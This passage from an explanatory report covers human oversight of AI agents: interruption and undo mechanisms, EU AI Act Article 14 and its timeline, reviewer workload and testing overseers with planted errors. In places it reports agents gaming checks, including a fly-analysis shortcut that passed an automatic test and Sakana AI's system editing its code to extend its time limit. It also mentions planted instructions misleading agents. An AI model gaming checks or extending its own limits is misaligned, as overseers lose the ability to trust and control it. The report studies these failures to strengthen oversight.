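A well-designed task has no such gap. The agent could connect the monitors to the new server, confirm that the readings arrive, and only then disconnect the old one. An overseer could stop the agent at any point and the nurses would still have a working system. Many databases offer a similar safeguard called a transaction, which groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. If the agent stops before the end, the database discards the unfinished changes.

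Transactions can't cover actions outside the database. Suppose an agent is refunding 400 customers and an overseer halts it after 230. If someone restarts the task from the beginning, the first 230 customers are refunded twice. The agent's tools should therefore record each refund as it happens and block any repeats.

Some stop buttons let requests already under way finish and block new ones. This avoids many half-finished changes, but it is the wrong choice when the request under way is the harmful one. An overseer may need two kinds of stop, one that waits for the next safe point and one that is immediate. Someone who knows the task should decide beforehand which steps must not be interrupted, because the overseer won't have time to do so in an emergency. If the control system fails, the hospital's agent should probably default to finishing its current move and then stopping, unlike the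 default for OpenAI's research jobs.

### Four ways to buy time

A halt limits the damage from an action that has already begun. The overseer can also arrange the work to leave more time to verify an action before its effects become permanent.

| Method | What the overseer can still lose | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release: act on a small part first | The first part | The fault appears only later or on a larger scale |
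| Delayed execution: wait before acting | Time | The agent can act by a route that skips the delay |
| Backup: keep a separate copy | Changes made since the copy | The agent can delete the copy too |
| Undo: reverse the action afterwards | Good changes made since the action | The effects have spread outside the system |

Staged release works best when mistakes show up quickly and often. If a faulty change affects 1% of customers, trying it on ten customers has about a 10% chance of reaching anyone affected. Trying it on 300 raises that chance to about 95%, though someone still has to check the results to notice the fault. Knight spread its installation over several days, but the orders that set off the fault didn't arrive until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not reveal it.

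OpenAI had a better result with a model designed to work for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited use by the company's own staff revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used those failures to build new tests and improve its monitoring, then restored limited access. Few people were using the model when the failures appeared, but those staff were still exposed to them.

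**Delayed execution** gives the overseer time before anything is lost. Railway's 48-hour delay, which Abdelwahab describes, would have covered the PocketOS deletion, but it applies to deleting whole storage volumes, not to every deletion. When another customer accidentally deleted tables from inside a database and asked Railway for the same help, a reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* said the case was very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume. The online shop's agent would also delete records from inside the database, so this delay would not protect them.

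**Backups** protect against more kinds of mistake, including ones that nobody notices for weeks, but restoring one loses whatever has changed since it was made. If Railway had not had its own snapshot, PocketOS would have had to rebuild three months of bookings from other records. The shop's rule on large deletions limits this loss by requiring a separate copy that matches the live records.

Undoing an action is usually the quickest way to recover, but more work can be lost as time passes. Replit's rollback discards everything done after the saved state, including good work. Suppose the shop takes 50 new orders an hour and notices a bad deletion after six hours. Rolling back the whole database would restore the deleted orders but lose 300 new ones. Restoring only the deleted records from a backup would keep the new orders, but someone would have to merge the two sets correctly.

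The choice depends mainly on where the effects go. A deletion stays inside the shop's own systems, so a delay, a backup or an undo function could each protect the data. An email can't be recalled once customers have read it, so a backup wouldn't help. If the shop's agent is about to email 5,000 customers about a discount, the shop could hold the messages for ten minutes in case someone spots an error, then send 50 and wait an hour for complaints before sending the rest. If complaints reveal that the discount is wrong, the shop has to honour it or apologise to 50 people instead of 5,000.

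## What law and guidance ask of overseers

Companies have mostly decided for themselves when to halt an agent and who may approve its actions. In the European Union, the AI Act will set some minimum requirements. Its Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI used for recruitment, credit scoring and ranking emergency calls. The article probably wouldn't cover the online shop's agent, because tidying an order database isn't among the uses the Act lists.

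Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, a supplier can't claim an exemption from the high-risk class solely because a human oversees the system, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. A tool that ranks job applicants would therefore normally stay high-risk even if a recruiter approved every ranking. The Commission opened a consultation on the draft in May 2026, as Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

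### What Article 14 requires

The text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
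- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The supplier can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

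Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest protection on the list. In the survey of 203 developers, those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve some actions without close review. An overseer who knows about the bias may still not have time to check the AI's output.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a system wrongly matched 100 people and each reviewer wrongly confirmed 10% of those matches, one reviewer would leave ten mistakes. Two would leave one if their errors were unrelated, but if five of those ten people looked enough like someone on the list to fool anyone, at least five mistakes would remain. Requiring two confirmations can also mean missing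 more true matches, since two reviewers who each confirm 90% of them might both confirm only 81%.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the second check where a mistake does serious harm.

### When the requirements start to apply

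As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
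|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

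### What the article leaves open

Article 14 sets no deadline for an overseer's answer, no default for when nobody answers, and no limit on how many cases one person may handle. Suppose an AI system ranks an emergency call as low priority, and the dispatcher has five seconds to look at it before the next call. The dispatcher can override the ranking but doesn't have time to check whether they should. A regulator could argue that this isn't effective oversight, but the article doesn't specify how much time would be enough.

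A European standard may fill some of these gaps. The German standards body published a draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026. It has clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where a person can't technically intervene in time. The public could comment until 7 October, according to DIN, so the final wording may differ. The Digital Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 14.

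### Practical advice from 2026

Recent guidance for agents mostly bases the amount of review on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and external messages. It also recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision on an action's risk level, because planted instructions that mislead the agent could also mislead a model that sorts its requests.

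A team might also relax its rules as an agent builds up a good record, but that takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful, the team would need to check about 3,000 similar actions in a row and find them all harmless. It would have to start again if a new model behaved differently.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides oversight into checking an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it runs, and steering it with limits and instructions given beforehand. Passi and Singh studied these practices in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks.

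One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then combine them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. On another group of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong result.

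Such reviews can take too long for an overseer with a deadline. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents worked together to find which two American presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Monitoring is quicker if the overseer knows what to look for. When an agent analyses how a fly walks, a researcher at the laboratory checks a graph of the fly's left and right legs, which should move alternately. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the graph would still look normal if the agent had attached every label to the wrong video frame, which can happen when it switches between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

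Steering avoids the deadline because the overseer sets the limits before work begins, but the agent must not be able to change them. When experiments by Sakana AI's automated research system ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

Mitchell and colleagues concentrate on what overseers need to keep doing the job well. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a model trained on approvals from tired overseers may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careless approval more likely.

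Only some of this advice has a measured benefit. Experiments such as the one with timed puzzles about alien medicines support asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer, at least in some tasks. The evidence for breaks, rotation and practice without AI comes largely from research into other kinds of work, and Mitchell and colleagues call for studies of how well such measures work with agents. Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows how oversight can fail, but it doesn't measure how much their recommendations would help.

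### When a reviewer does not answer

AWS recommends a time limit for every approval request. Without one, the agent may wait indefinitely. If no one responds in time, the system can notify a second reviewer, pass the request to management or use a safe fallback, "typically blocking the operation".

AWS cites no test of this rule. After their second mistaken shot in 2003, the US Army's Patriot crews needed permission for each launch, but there were no further missile attacks, so that rule was not tested either. The main argument for blocking is therefore a comparison of harms, which favours blocking when a harmful action would do much more damage than a needless refusal.

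The time limits also have to fit the deadline. The shop's import starts in ten minutes. If the system waits five minutes for the first reviewer and then contacts the engineer, the engineer still has time for a two-minute answer. With a fifteen-minute limit, the system would still be waiting for the first reviewer when the import began.

Blocking a request by default fails when doing nothing is also dangerous. Suppose a hospital's AI security agent asks at 3 a.m. to disconnect the server that runs the patient monitors, and nobody answers. Blocking the request may let an attack spread, but approving it may cut off the nurses' readings. The hospital could prepare a third option that cuts the server off from everything except the monitors. Staff would need to test it beforehand, in case the monitors depend on another machine they had overlooked.

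The system should record expired requests separately from refusals. Fifty expired requests in a month suggest that the hospital needs more people on call, while fifty refusals suggest a problem with the agent or its instructions.

### Who receives an escalated case

AWS suggests passing a request to management, but a manager with authority may not be able to judge it. Passi and Singh recommend giving oversight only to people with enough time, training, authority and knowledge of the subject. Overseers who lack these may be blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

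*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, has the most specific list of powers. Under this framework, reviewers should be able to stop an agent, pause its work, remove its access to tools, undo staged actions and switch to manual operation.

None of these proposals is backed by a trial, but accidents show why both knowledge and authority matter. The commander who authorised the USS Vincennes to fire had authority but no live data. The controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger before the collision over Überlingen but couldn't reach the colleague directing the aircraft.

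The next table applies the earlier cost formula to the shop's irreversible deletion, which has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100,000. It assumes that asking someone costs 5 and that they answer in time. The manager's and engineer's accuracy figures are also assumptions.

| Choice | Harmful deletions caught | Harmless deletions approved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block without asking | 100% | 0% | 99 |
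| Ask the engineer who designed the table | 99% | 99% | about 16 |
| Ask a manager who doesn't know the table | 20% | 97% | about 808 |

Asking the manager costs about eight times as much as blocking the deletion. The manager may also be responsible for finishing the import on time, which is a reason to approve the deletion. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from the work they approve.

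The engineer could also fail because they know the deletion is wrong but have no authority to cancel the import. The shop should therefore decide in advance that whoever answers the call can block the deletion and postpone the import without asking anyone else.

AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences. The reasoning can be persuasive without being correct, so Anthropic hides it from Claude Code's automated reviewer. With only a few minutes to decide, the engineer should first look at facts that a separate program has checked, such as the dates of the newest orders the command would delete.

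### When requests exceed review capacity

Reid and colleagues propose a review budget, which limits how many requests each reviewer handles in a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. If requests exceed the budget, the system must slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers. They report no trial of such budgets. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but that experiment can't show what the limit should be.

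Slowing agents down works only if it reduces the number of new requests. Suppose 30 requests arrive each hour and an overseer can examine 20. After an eight-hour shift, 80 are waiting, and clearing them would take another four hours. If the agents wait longer for each answer while new tasks keep arriving, the queue will still grow. The team has to pause some of the work or change which requests need human review.

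The budget may also fail in an emergency. An attack on the hospital's network could produce 60 urgent requests in ten minutes, with no unimportant agents to pause and no extra reviewers awake. The hospital would need to decide beforehand which actions agents can take without approval, such as disconnecting office laptops.

Overseers can reduce their load by approving a routine type of action once. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a particular command, set of parameters or resource, and making it easy to withdraw. Even a narrow approval can become unsafe. If a team lets an agent delete records from a test table and someone later stores customer records there, the agent can delete those too.

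Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how often they overrule the agent, to see whether reviewers are overloaded. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use such data to monitor staff, and that people may change their behaviour to improve their figures. An overseer judged by time spent on each request could, for instance, leave a request open without reviewing it.

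### Testing overseers with planted errors

Overseers find it harder to pass a test with planted errors just by looking busy, because they have to find something wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend mixing known mistakes into the requests and measuring how many of the mistakes people catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that an overseer needs a break, a different task or more training.

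A few planted errors are not enough to measure one person's catch rate precisely. If an overseer catches 16 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. If ten similar overseers together catch 160 out of 200, the range for the group narrows to about 74% to 85%. A single miss might justify a short break, since a break causes little disruption, but it is poor evidence that someone needs retraining.

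Reid and colleagues also propose using real past requests. Reviewers first judge these requests with enough time and resources to establish the right answers. The team then compares those answers with what overseers catch at their normal workload.

Suppose careful review of old requests finds 20 harmful ones, and new overseers catch 18 of them with plenty of time but only nine at their normal pace. The team should then give overseers fewer requests or more time for each. If they catch only nine even with plenty of time, extra time won't solve the problem, and they probably need better information or more knowledge of the system.
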